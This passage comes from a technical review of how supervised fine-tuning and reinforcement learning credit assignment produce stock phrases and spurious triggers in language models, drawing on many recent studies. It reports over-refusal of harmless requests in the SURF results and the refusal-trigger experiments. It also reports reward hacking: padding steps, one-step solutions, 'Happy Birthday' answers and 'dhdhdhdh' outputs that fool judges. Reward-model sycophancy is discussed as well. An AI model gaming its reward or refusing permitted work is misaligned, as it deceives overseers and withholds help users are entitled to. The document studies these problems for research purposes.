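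Coarse credit is especially hard to identify as a cause from counts of a habit because it is so common. If a developer trained both MiMo V2.5 Pro and V2.6 Pro with uniform credit, that alone can't explain why only one of them swears. It could still have contributed in combination with something that changed, such as the reward, the examples, the tasks or luck. Comparing a pretrained model with its post-trained version doesn't isolate the effect of coarse credit either, since post-training changes all of these at once.

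To test whether uniform credit causes a habit, researchers would need to train the same model several times with the same prompts and reward, changing only how credit is divided among the tokens. If the habit grew under uniform credit but not under finer credit, uniform credit would be a cause. None of these investigations made that comparison.

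## What supervised fine-tuning copies from its examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can teach a model a habit without any reward, and it has no failed responses to make a stray phrase less likely again. The examples usually come from a person, a different model or an earlier version of the same model, as when OpenAI reused responses that mentioned goblins. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) therefore classes SFT as off-policy rather than on-policy. It warns that behaviour a model learns from text it did not write can fail when the model has to continue from its own.

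### Towards the frequency in the examples

At each position in an example, SFT raises the raw score of the token that the example contains and lowers the scores of all the others. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, write out this gradient for a single token. Averaged over all the examples that reach the same prefix $s$, the push on the raw score of token $v$ is

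$$q(v \mid s) - \pi_\theta(v \mid s)$$

where $q(v \mid s)$ is the share of those examples that continue with $v$.

Suppose 30% of the examples end with "I hope this helps", and the model starts out using the phrase 5% of the time. If we treat the phrase as one choice, as before, each example with the phrase pushes its score up by 0.95, and each example without it pushes the score down by 0.05. The average push is 0.3 × 0.95 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.25. This average shrinks as the model uses the phrase more, and reaches zero when the model uses it 30% of the time. The push is the same whether or not the examples with the phrase are better than the rest.

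If the current model had written the examples, $q$ would equal $\pi_\theta$ and the push would be zero from the start, which is the cancellation described earlier. If another writer produced them, the model moves towards that writer's habits. But its use of the phrase stops at 30%, whereas a slight preference in a reward model can make a phrase appear in nearly every response. Real training only approximates this, because developers stop early and all prefixes share the same parameters.

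Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, tested a case very close to this example. They noticed that Tülu 3 often ends its solutions with "I hope it is correct" when a mathematics question has two numbered parts. The pattern appears in more than 100,000 of its SFT examples, and 93% of the responses to such questions contain the phrase. They then trained models on different mixtures of these examples, with the phrase deleted from some of them. How often the trained models used the phrase depended on the mixture. Models trained without the phrase in their SFT examples never used it, so the habit didn't come from pretraining.

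### How a coincidence becomes a trigger

The model learns how often a phrase follows each kind of prompt, not only how often it occurs overall. Any feature of the prompt that helps predict the response can therefore come to trigger it.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, of which 100 are requests for code. The word "elucidate" appears in 17 of the coding prompts and three of the others. The odds that a response contains code are 1 to 9 in the whole dataset but 17 to 3 when the prompt contains "elucidate", so the word multiplies the odds by 51. Now suppose a user asks the model to elucidate a line of poetry, and a question about poetry would normally get code 1% of the time. If the model treats the topic and the word as independent evidence, the chance of code rises to 34%.

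All 17 of those coding examples may be excellent, but whoever wrote the coding prompts liked the word, and few of the other prompts used it.

### A search for misplaced behaviour

Murray and colleagues call this problem "chunky post-training" because developers assemble their data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. A chunk can also differ from the rest in vocabulary or layout, which gives the model a cue that nobody intended. Their search tool, SURF, looks for a chosen kind of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right:

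1. The software draws up to five short descriptions of prompts from a large list, such as "the query is in Russian".
2. A language model writes a prompt that fits all of them, and the model under test answers it. A typical round has 360 prompts.
3. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure.
4. The next round draws more often on the descriptions that led to high scores. A run usually settles within 5 to 15 rounds.

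In one reported failure, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the question "Is 5+8=13?" with "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." It rejected most small sums phrased this way. The wording mattered, but in no obvious pattern. In 20 tries of each question, Haiku always said no to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The model plainly had the right sum. Training the model to challenge false premises might have taught it to answer such questions with a rebuttal, but this is a guess, because Anthropic's training data aren't public.

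The table shows what percentage of SURF's final 75 outputs were failures, for each model and type of behaviour.

| Model | Needless refusal | Wrong rebuttal | Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | Needless code | Needless mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
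| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

SURF keeps the prompts that worked best, so these figures are not failure rates in ordinary use. A figure of 100% means that the search ended with 75 harmless requests that the model refused. A low figure may mean that the model is robust or that the search went badly. The descriptions also came from Tülu 3's own training prompts, which may have made that model's faults easier to find.

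The failures were repeatable, though. Murray and colleagues rewrote the most successful prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. The failures generally recurred in tens of percent of the answers, except in the mathematics category. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made failures in the Claude models much rarer but didn't eliminate them.

### From the behaviour back to the examples

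To find causes, Murray and colleagues studied Tülu 3, whose developers published all its training data. Their tracing tool, TURF, uses a language model to list ten features of the prompt and ten of the response for each of about 940,000 SFT examples. It then groups similar prompt features. When Tülu 3 fails, a language model identifies what is wrong with the response. TURF finds the 1,000 response features in the training data most similar to that flaw and counts how many came from each kind of prompt. The suspected trigger is the feature of the failing prompt with the highest count.

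Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code in answer to language questions, and TURF linked this to formal, elaborate vocabulary, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. A feature that is common throughout the data would also get a high count, so the count alone isn't enough evidence. But 85% of the roughly 2,000 uses of "elucidate" in the data are in a single coding dataset.

Murray and colleagues traced several other habits to the data:

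- Tülu 3 sometimes credits its own maker, the Allen Institute for AI, with other companies' models. Only 220 examples teach it where it came from, and it applies them too widely.
- It refuses harmless questions about the iPhone 13. Several examples refuse to give technical details of that phone.
- It gives short answers, often a single word, to logic questions laid out like the data-extraction tasks in its training set. Putting 1,500 such questions into that layout cut the length of its answers by 70% and its accuracy by 14%, while Qwen2-7B, trained on other data, hardly changed.
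- It answers some simple questions with a short story, because some of its examples do just that. Here the data are simply bad.

The clearest case involves LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the others, and 65% of the responses use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it makes up the library's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to questions without changing their meaning, the model used sympy 50% more often and got more answers wrong.

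### Changing the examples

About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples correct a false claim about an invention, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. After training, the model also rejected the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained new models, varying the number of these corrections and of ordinary answers about real inventions. Models trained with fewer corrections or more ordinary answers rejected fewer true claims, and all the models still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. Wrong rebuttals also became rarer when the researchers left out the larger dataset containing the corrections, about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back.

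This is the strongest evidence in the study, because only the data changed. The experiments didn't include the reinforcement learning that normally follows SFT. To study its effect, Murray and colleagues compared the published versions of Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Some learned patterns grew stronger and others weaker, but they generally didn't disappear. Murray and colleagues found no way to predict which patterns would strengthen and which would weaken.

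It is unsurprising that a harmless pattern, such as leaving out the usual introduction before Python code, survives reinforcement learning, because checking the final answer does not consistently discourage it. The sympy habit is harder to explain, because it lowered accuracy and still survived reinforcement learning on mathematics. Perhaps too few of the training problems triggered it, but nobody has checked.

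A habit that seems to come from preference training can also start in SFT. Bhalla and colleagues removed examples of a questionable kind of fan fiction from a DPO dataset, but DPO on the remaining data still made the model more inclined to write it. They then found a much larger cluster of such examples in the SFT data.

### Planted patterns under SFT, DPO and KTO

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared SFT with DPO and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), two methods that also use bad responses. KTO learns from responses labelled good or bad and doesn't need them in pairs. The researchers planted an irrelevant pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data, for example by making every good answer contain a date and every bad one lack it. They trained and tested 162 models, one for each combination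 of nine datasets, three sizes of Llama model, three methods and two levels of contamination.

The table gives average accuracy in percent, with 10% of the data affected and then with 90%.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, good answers contain certain words | 55.1, 56.7 | 77.5, 78.1 | 80.2, 80.7 |
| Mathematics, all answers between 1 and 5 | 53.8, 64.3 | 78.7, 77.9 | 80.0, 75.1 |
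| Questions on a document, good answers contain certain words | 46.6, 46.9 | 30.5, 30.7 | 31.1, 30.6 |
| Questions on a document, good answers contain a date | 39.9, 42.3 | 31.1, 30.2 | 30.4, 31.7 |
| Questions on a document, answer always late in the text | 43.9, 32.0 | 30.5, 30.1 | 30.2, 29.0 |
| Questions on a document, good answer always "no answer" | 46.5, 10.8 | 30.9, 28.4 | 30.7, 20.0 |
| Following instructions, three-word vocabulary | 38.5, 32.9 | 40.1, 37.1 | 38.4, 39.9 |

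On two more instruction tasks, SFT scored zero and the other methods stayed below 14%.

DPO and KTO did much better in mathematics, and SFT did better on most of the document questions. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere. But most of these gaps already exist when only 10% of the data contain the pattern, so they are weak evidence of the pattern's effect. The change in scores as that share rises from 10% to 90% is better evidence. Apart from KTO's 10.7-point fall on "no answer", SFT had the three largest falls of any method. SFT lost 35.7 points on that dataset, as expected of a method that copies, because a model that says "no answer" about as often as its examples do will get most questions wrong.

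Even this doesn't show that bad examples protect a model, because the DPO models may have picked up less of the planted patterns simply because DPO changed them less. SFT went through its data three times with a learning rate nearly seven times that of DPO, which went through its data once. The planted words and dates also appeared only in the good answers, so comparing those with the bad ones reinforces the pattern. Testing whether bad examples cancel a pattern would require planting it equally often in good and bad answers. SFT should then copy the pattern, while DPO should not change how often it appears. Counting how often the trained models reproduce the pattern would also help, since Shuieh and colleagues measured only accuracy.

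### Is the fault in the data?

Several research groups argue that SFT's bad habits come from unbalanced data rather than from giving every token equal weight. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trained models to play Sokoban with the moves always named up, down, left and right. When new instructions renamed the moves with numbers, letters or symbols, the models never succeeded. In a trick version that showed the new names but accepted only the old ones, they succeeded at least 90% of the time, so they still knew how to play but were ignoring the instructions. Lin and colleagues then gave the moves random names in each training example. With the same loss and equal token weights, success with unfamiliar names rose to between 84% and 92%. Penalties that kept the model close to its starting point helped less and usually made it worse at the original game.

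More data helps only if it contains the cue. In the "elucidate" example, thousands of extra questions without the word would leave the odds at 17 to 3 whenever the word appears, while about 180 ordinary questions containing it would remove its effect. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, found much the same with refusals. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model to refuse harmful requests and mixed in about 22,000 general-purpose harmless examples. The model then refused 95.75% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. When they replaced the harmless examples with 248 new ones, made by removing only the harmful part of the harmful requests, refusals on GSM8K fell to 0.99%. But the model still refused 59% of the harmless requests in the hardest test, and on one benchmark it complied with 8% of harmful requests instead of 1.4%.

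So the reply is largely right about triggers, but it works less well for a phrase that appears in 30% of examples of every kind. Such data are perfectly balanced across prompts, yet SFT will still teach the model to use the phrase.

A change to the training method can also reduce an unwanted association, without rebalancing the data or singling out any tokens. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. The chance of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political prompts rose from 33.6% to 47.3%. They then found the main direction in which training had moved each part of the network, started again from the original model, and removed that direction from every update. Training on the same posts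 this way raised the chance to only 39.7%. The model's financial advice was better than after ordinary fine-tuning, but still worse than the original model's. The method assumes that the unwanted trait causes the strongest change. If the task causes it instead, the method could remove something useful.

How far SFT generalises also depends on two factors that neither side of this argument stresses. One is training length. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that performance on unfamiliar tasks first fell and later recovered during training, so a short run can make SFT look worse than it is. The other is the model's initial capability, which has to be high enough for SFT to generalise.

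### What uneven token weights could fix

In SFT, developers can multiply each token's loss by a weight so that some tokens count more than others. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the weights are fixed, the model's probability for each token moves towards the token's frequency in the data times its weight, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In PriFT, for example, the weight is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives the token. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) instead uses the current model's probability, which changes during training.

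The table applies these formulas to the phrase that ends 30% of the examples and 5% of the model's own responses. It covers two cases, one where all the other responses share one ending and one where they are split evenly among ten different endings.

| Weight on each token | Phrase's final share, one alternative | Phrase's final share, ten alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30% | 30% |
| Starting model's probability | 2% | 18% |
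| Current model's probability | 0% | 100% |

DFT can therefore make a stock phrase universal if it is the most common ending in the data, or eliminate it if it is not. This is the limit of long training in an idealised case, but in Hu and colleagues' experiments DFT did quickly concentrate probability on a few tokens. Weights from the starting model reduce learning of unfamiliar phrases and of unfamiliar but useful steps equally.

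In their own method, Hu and colleagues show the frozen model the correct answer before reading off the token weights. A token then gets extra weight if it makes that answer more likely. The method improved accuracy in mathematics and coding. But a phrase with no bearing on the answer gets an extra factor of one, so its weight is the same as in the second row of the table.

Developers who know which phrase they want to remove can give its tokens a weight of zero. Li and colleagues point out that weights of zero or more can weaken the push towards a token in an example but can't reverse it. The phrase would still disappear in the case above, because the other 70% of the examples would keep pushing towards different endings. If every example contained the phrase, nothing would push against it, and the model would keep any habit it started with.

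Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, deleted the stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", from safety examples and kept the explanation of why the request was dangerous. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained on the full responses refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while one trained on the explanations alone gave the steps. On a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the share answered rose from 39% to 71%. Both versions of the model complied with 2% of one set of harmful requests, but on another set compliance rose from 2% to 6%.

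Even with no stock refusals in its training data, the model still failed to answer 29% of the harmless questions properly. The share it answered rose to 80% with explanations that named the particular danger, compared with 66% with generic ones, so the rest of the text matters too.

Token weights can do little to stop a model from learning the wrong trigger for a response when every word of the response is right. A model trained on "James Watt did not invent the airplane" wrongly carries the word "not" over to Franklin, who did invent the lightning rod. But "not" is the most important word in the sentence, so any sensible method of dividing credit would give it a high weight, and lowering that weight would make the model worse at rejecting false claims. The model lacks examples of the same kind of question about people who did invent the thing named.

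## Whether finer credit removes artifacts

If uniform credit causes a habit, dividing the credit more finely should make the habit rarer. Lou and colleagues' correction for implausible tokens is a mild version of this, and Zhang lists 56 credit assignment methods published between January 2024 and July 2026. But researchers usually design these methods to raise accuracy or speed up training, so their results provide little direct evidence about habits.

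### Scoring each step

Process reward models score the steps of a solution. They learn from steps that people have labelled right or wrong, or from automatic labels. A program labels a step by having the policy continue from it several times and checking how often the policy reaches the right answer. The trained model gives each step $t$ a probability $q_t$ of being correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a version in which the reward for the step can be $\log q_t$.

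The rule for combining these scores can also create artifacts. Suppose four steps of a solution each have a probability of 0.9 and a fifth, which is wrong, has a probability of 0.2. The policy then adds ten trivial steps, each with a probability of 0.95.

| Rule for combining scores | Five steps | With ten trivial steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of probabilities | 3.8 | 13.3 |
| Average probability | 0.76 | 0.89 |
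| Sum of logarithms | −2.03 | −2.54 |
| Lowest probability | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Summing or averaging the probabilities rewards the padding. The logarithms are negative, so summing them penalises every extra step, including useful ones.

Models learn to exploit rules that reward individual steps. In *ScalePRM* (2025), when the average step score made up 40% of the reward, models split simple operations into many tiny steps. Under another rule, which scored the fraction of steps that were correct, they put the whole solution into a single step and scored one out of one. *Stop Summation* (2025) found that summing step scores led a model to write more thinking and less of the solution. In another failure, the model answered mathematics problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The paper proposes using the lowest step score instead, so that a model can't make up for a bad step by adding good ones.

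*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques. The model received a process reward based on how closely its critiques matched human ones, as well as an outcome reward. Late in training, it repeated identical critiques and its responses became very long. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

In all these cases, feedback on steps made padding or other odd behaviour worse. But a process reward model also introduces a new reward, so the failures don't show what happens when training divides the same reward more finely.

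Karpathy raised a related objection in the interview with Patel. Developers often use a language model to judge partial work, and a policy trained against such a judge will almost certainly find text that the judge wrongly scores highly. In Karpathy's example, the reward jumped to a perfect score, as if the model had solved all of mathematics. Its solutions began normally and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as certainly correct because its training data had contained nothing similar. Developers can add that string to the training data with a score of zero, but the new judge will have other weaknesses. Karpathy thinks these may get harder to find with each round, but isn't sure.

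The judge in this example saw whole solutions, and partial work is probably harder to judge because it has no final answer to check. Karpathy's estimate that such training might work for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000, seems too pessimistic as a general rule. Despite the failures above, *ScalePRM* reports that, on competition mathematics, training with its judge worked better than training on known correct answers.

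### Sampling continuations

Developers can also keep the original reward and estimate how much each part of a response changed the chance of earning it. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, did this as follows:

1. The software cuts each response at five fixed positions, which gives six segments.
2. The model writes several new continuations from each cut, four in the main version, and a program checks their answers.
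3. The share of correct continuations is an estimate of the value at that cut, meaning the probability of success from there.
4. A segment's credit is the value at its end minus the value at its start. Training adds this to the usual GRPO advantage.

In the earlier response to 17 × 6, the chance of success might be 25% at the start and still 25% after the filler phrase. It might then rise to 40% after the useful split, fall to 15% after the mistake, and reach 100% once the check has produced 102. The changes are 0, +0.15, −0.25 and +0.85, which add up to 0.75, the reward of 1 minus the initial 25% chance. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, uniform credit would give 0.75 to every part, including the filler and the mistake.

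Real estimates are much noisier. With four continuations from each cut and a success rate near 50%, a segment that changes nothing will typically get a credit of about 0.35, positive or negative. Reducing that error to one percentage point would take about 5,000 continuations from each cut. Cutting at fixed positions also gives filler the same credit as the other text in its segment.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this method led GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. But the continuations took up 91% of the tokens the model generated. With the same number of tokens, GRPO made 584 updates instead of 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead. With the same training time, it finished 7.8 points ahead. Using one continuation per cut reduced GRPO's lead but didn't eliminate it.

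These drawbacks are a good reason not to use the method in ordinary training, but they matter less in research on habits, where researchers can compare models after the same number of updates.

### When credit can be identified

Zhang gives a condition under which such comparisons are reliable. Let $a$ be what the model did at some point and $a'$ an alternative. The credit for $a$ is the average difference in reward between the two:

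$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{run with } a) - R(\text{run with } a')\big]$$

If the software restores the same state before each run and continues both runs under the same rules, the average of the measured differences is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$. But $\Delta$ still depends on which alternative is used for comparison. "Okay, here we go" may earn no credit compared with "Let's see" but, if the reward includes a length penalty, negative credit compared with starting the calculation at once.

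Restoring the state is hard when an agent has modified a database or visited a web page that has since changed. Even for plain text it can be inexact, because reprocessing a prefix does not always reproduce the internal state the model originally continued from.

Zhang's other result is that without restoring the state, text and outcomes may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a server has a hidden setting that is on half the time. An agent uses tool A whenever the setting is on and tool B whenever it is off, and every run succeeds. These records fit two opposite situations:

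| What is true of the tools | Average effect of using A instead of B |
|---|---|
| A always works, B works only when the setting is off | Success rises by 50 points |
| B always works, A works only when the setting is on | Success falls by 50 points |

No amount of such data is enough to distinguish the two. However, the example requires the agent's choice to depend on something missing from the record. When a language model samples a token and the record contains the full prefix, the choice can't depend on a hidden setting, so enough runs from that prefix would give the right sign. The result therefore matters more for agents with incomplete records than for reasoning within one response. But responses to the same prompt soon diverge, so ordinary training provides few runs from the same prefix.

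Zhang treats scores from process reward models, judges and learned value functions as proxies for credit unless researchers have checked them against suitable continuations or alternative actions.

### A value function that reads other attempts

A learned value function avoids sampling continuations for every new response, but it has to predict success from unfinished text. It needs some idea of both the correct answer and what the policy is likely to write next. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, give it other attempts at the same problem to read:

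1. Qwen3-1.7B writes 32 attempts at each problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong.
2. The value function, another copy of the same model, reads other attempts with their marks, followed by the attempt it has to evaluate.
3. At every token of that attempt, it predicts the probability of success. Training compares these predictions with the actual result.
4. In the version with the finest credit, a token's credit is the change in the prediction once the model has written it.

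The policy is never given the other attempts, so it can't come to rely on them. The value function must not be given the result of the attempt it is evaluating. If it were, it could output that result at every token, its prediction would never change, and no token would get any credit. Manvi and colleagues tried giving it the result and found no correlation between the resulting token values and those from the version without it.

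To test the predictions, they sampled eight continuations from each of nine points in 16 attempts. In the middle third of an attempt, using the other attempts cut the average squared error from 0.29 to 0.12. The typical error was still about 35 percentage points, partly because the predictions were compared with only eight continuations at each point.

They then trained the policy with PPO, which has a setting $\lambda$ for how much later changes in value count towards a token's credit:

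$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^{l}\,\big[V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\big]$$

The last value is the actual reward. At $\lambda = 1$, the sum equals the reward minus the value before the token. At $\lambda = 0$, the sum includes only the immediate change. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the influence of later changes halves about every 69 tokens.

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5% | 72.4% |
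| GRPO | 19.0% | 79.6% |
| Ordinary value function, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 17.3% | 78.9% |
| Ordinary value function, $\lambda = 0$ | 11.5% | 71.5% |
| Value function with other attempts, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 16.6% | 79.8% |
| Value function with other attempts, $\lambda = 0$ | 29.3% | 84.7% |

Only $\lambda$ differs between the last two rows, so they are good evidence that narrower credit helps accuracy when the value function is good enough. The ten-point lead over GRPO on AIME is harder to interpret because, although each method trained the policy on 1,024 new responses, the value function had already learned from a large collection of graded attempts. Singh and colleagues, who count every token a method generates during training, found that a simpler learned value function scored within two points of GRPO.

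Very narrow credit could also create habits. Suppose the value function predicts a higher chance of success after "Let me double-check" because the phrase often accompanies correct answers. At $\lambda = 0$, the phrase gets credit for that rise even if it doesn't affect the answer. At $\lambda = 1$, its credit depends on the result, so the value function's error wouldn't consistently raise it. Manvi and colleagues trained on a fixed set of responses with a fixed value function, which gave the policy little chance to exploit such errors.

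### Replaying a response with different information

Some methods look for important tokens by changing the text around them. Khandoga and colleagues hide a stretch of reasoning, measure how far the probability of the answer drops, and give more credit to stretches that cause larger drops. This raised accuracy on GSM8K for three models, and reversing the weights hurt performance. Calculations got more credit than scaffolding, but the paper reports gains in accuracy and speed, not a reduction in the trained models' filler.

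Developers often combine several rewards, such as one for format and one for a correct result. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MRTPO, a method that tries to assign each reward to the tokens it depends on. MRTPO builds on GDPO, a variant of GRPO that compares each reward with the group separately but still gives every token of a response the same total. In one example, a model writes a database query that reads a nonexistent table called "telefone".

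1. The software adds the information behind every reward to the prompt: the required format, the database error and a correct query.
2. It makes a second version of the prompt without the information for one reward, such as the error message.
3. The model rereads its own response after each version, without writing anything new, and the software records the probabilities it gives to every possible next token.
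4. Tokens where these probabilities differ most get a larger share of that reward's advantage. Here the error message mainly affects "telefone".

If $q_t$ is the difference at token $t$ and $\bar{q}$ the average over the response, the token's weight is

$$w_t = (1-\beta) + \beta\, \frac{q_t}{\bar{q}}$$

Zhai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, so even a token with no measured relevance keeps half its credit. In the database task, 80% of the total difference fell on just over a quarter of the tokens. The remaining tokens therefore kept an average of about 64% of the credit they would have had under GDPO.

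On six sets of database questions, MRTPO raised average accuracy from 67.3% to 68.6% with a 3-billion-parameter model and from 71.6% to 73.2% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Shuffling the token weights within each response removed the larger model's gain, so it matters which tokens get which weights. MRTPO also sped up learning on tool use. After ten training steps, a small model followed the required format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% under GDPO.

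A large difference in probabilities doesn't mean that a token helped. In the response to 17 × 6, knowing the correct answer would probably make the model much less likely to write 48 for 7 × 6, so the mistake would look highly relevant. MRTPO uses the same weights for positive and negative advantages, so in a successful response it could reinforce the mistake more than GDPO would. MRTPO should work better on filler, whose probability the extra information is less likely to affect.

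### Credit that follows the reward model

When the reward comes from a neural network, its gradients provide another source of token credit. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, use them to estimate whether making a token more likely would raise or lower the reward model's score. If $d_t$ is this estimate, $A$ the response's usual advantage and $T$ its length, the token's advantage is

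$$\tilde{A}_t = A \, T \, \mathrm{softmax}_t(A\, d_t / \tau)$$

The softmax turns the estimates into positive shares that add up to one, and $\tau$ controls how uneven they are. In the main experiments, most weights could range from a quarter to four times the uniform amount. A token that lowers the score of a good response still gains credit, but less than the others.

Hu and colleagues used the same reward, starting models and number of responses for GRPO and their own method. The table lists GRPO's results first. The win rates come from AlpacaEval, where a language model compares responses with reference answers.

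| Starting model | Reward model's score | Win rate | Length compared with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, lightly fine-tuned | 10.87, 13.35 | 37.4%, 49.6% | Shorter |
| Qwen3-14B, official assistant | 13.75, 14.43 | 72.8%, 73.7% | Longer |
| Llama 3.1 8B, lightly fine-tuned | 4.55, 11.80 | 9.7%, 12.6% | Shorter |
| Llama 3.1 8B, official assistant | 19.61, 24.73 | 21.6%, 27.1% | Similar |

People also preferred the new method's responses. Seven evaluators chose among the outputs of four methods on 120 prompts, and the new method won on 65% of them, against 17% for GRPO. So a higher score from the reward model went with better responses here.

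But a policy trained with the same method should also learn the reward model's biases more efficiently. The Qwen experiments used one of the reward models in which Fein and colleagues had found sycophancy and a bias against expressions of doubt. Hu and colleagues did not test whether their trained policies became more sycophantic or overconfident. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, that more efficient training makes a badly specified reward easier to optimise.

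One example from Hu and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell good credit from bias. A response refers to "The Greek Empire, or more accurately, Ancient Greece", and "accurately" gets a very high weight. Hu and colleagues present this as credit for more precise terminology. But "accurately" only introduces the correction, which is "Ancient Greece". A reward model that scores precise-sounding words highly could produce the same weight, and "or more accurately" could then become a stock phrase.

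### What the researchers measured

None of these credit assignment experiments counted stock phrases or measured flattery before and after training. Besides the padding under process rewards, the closest evidence is response length. In Zhai and colleagues' database experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model's responses were 40% shorter and slightly more accurate under MRTPO than under GDPO, so the extra text under GDPO was probably unnecessary.

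This is the best evidence here that finer credit can reduce padding. Zhai and colleagues attribute the reduction to giving less credit to reasoning that has no effect on the query. That can't be the whole explanation, because the pushes on neutral text should cancel on average even under uniform credit. MRTPO also gives extra format credit to the tags around the reasoning, which might teach the model to end its reasoning sooner. When Zhai and colleagues shuffled the weights as a control, they measured accuracy, not length, so the control doesn't show what reduced the padding.

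Hu and colleagues' results suggest that finer credit has no consistent effect on response length. Responses became shorter in two settings, stayed about the same length in one, and became longer in another.

Singh and colleagues noticed a change in one habit, as models gradually stopped boxing their answers. But this came from the default checker, which accepted the last number in a response if it found no boxed answer. A stricter checker that accepted only boxed answers prevented the change without lowering accuracy.

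### An experiment that would decide it

The comparison missing from the investigations of released models, in which only the division of credit changes, could start from a harmless planted habit. Researchers would fine-tune a model to open 20% of its responses with a particular phrase, regardless of the prompt, and then train copies of it with a reward for the final answer only:

- One set of copies gets uniform credit.
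- Another gets credit from sampled continuations, with enough of them to make the estimates reliable.
- A control set gets the same fine-grained weights, shuffled among the tokens of each response. Uneven weights can affect training even when they carry no information.

If training reinforces whatever successful responses contain, the phrase should become more common in most runs with uniform credit and stay near 20% with finer credit. If the reinforcement of incidental features cancels out, the phrase should stay near 20% on average under both methods, but its rate should vary more from run to run under uniform credit. If the final rates had a standard deviation of five percentage points across runs, the average of twenty runs would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, small enough to detect a consistent rise from 20% to 25%.

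The researchers should repeat the experiment with a small bonus for the phrase. The phrase should then spread under both kinds of credit, perhaps sooner with finer credit. Runs with and without clipping would show whether uniform credit causes the habit only with a particular update rule. Comparing the models at equal accuracy, as well as after equal numbers of updates, would help separate the effect of credit from that of faster learning.

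A planted phrase may not behave like flattery or a habit from pretraining, so the researchers should count natural habits too. Zhai et al. and Hu et al. have already trained models with the same rewards but different credit, including versions with shuffled weights. If they kept the models or the models' responses, they could count the stock phrases without new training.

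## Whether artifacts can be removed from the training signal

Developers can also keep rewarding whole responses but remove the unwanted feature from what training rewards. Bhalla and colleagues, who tested this approach most thoroughly, treat a reward as a sum of scores for separate concepts. They aim to find those concepts in a preference dataset before training, identify the ones nobody meant to reward, and cancel their scores in the sum.

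### Finding what preferred responses have in common

The search relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a language model's internal state in terms of about 65,000 features, of which about 128 are active at a typical token. Many of these features match something a person would recognise, such as a refusal or a table. The main version has four steps:

1. The software runs both responses of each pair through the model and records which features are active in each.
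2. It groups features that tend to be active together, which gives 814 groups.
3. It sorts the pairs into 512 clusters by what their responses contain, ignoring which response won.
4. For each feature group and each cluster, it measures how much more often the features appear in preferred responses than in rejected ones, and subtracts the same figure for the rest of the dataset.

Without the subtraction, almost any feature could look preferred just because preferred responses were longer. The search also discards results that point in opposite directions in the two halves of the data. A second version of the search starts from the prompts and looks for features that training would encourage for only one kind of prompt.

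Bhalla and colleagues searched Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs from the Allen Institute for AI, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on it with DPO. The main version's predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed, and the prompt version's for 58%. Both figures come from prompts in Dolci, so they don't show how well the predictions would hold elsewhere.

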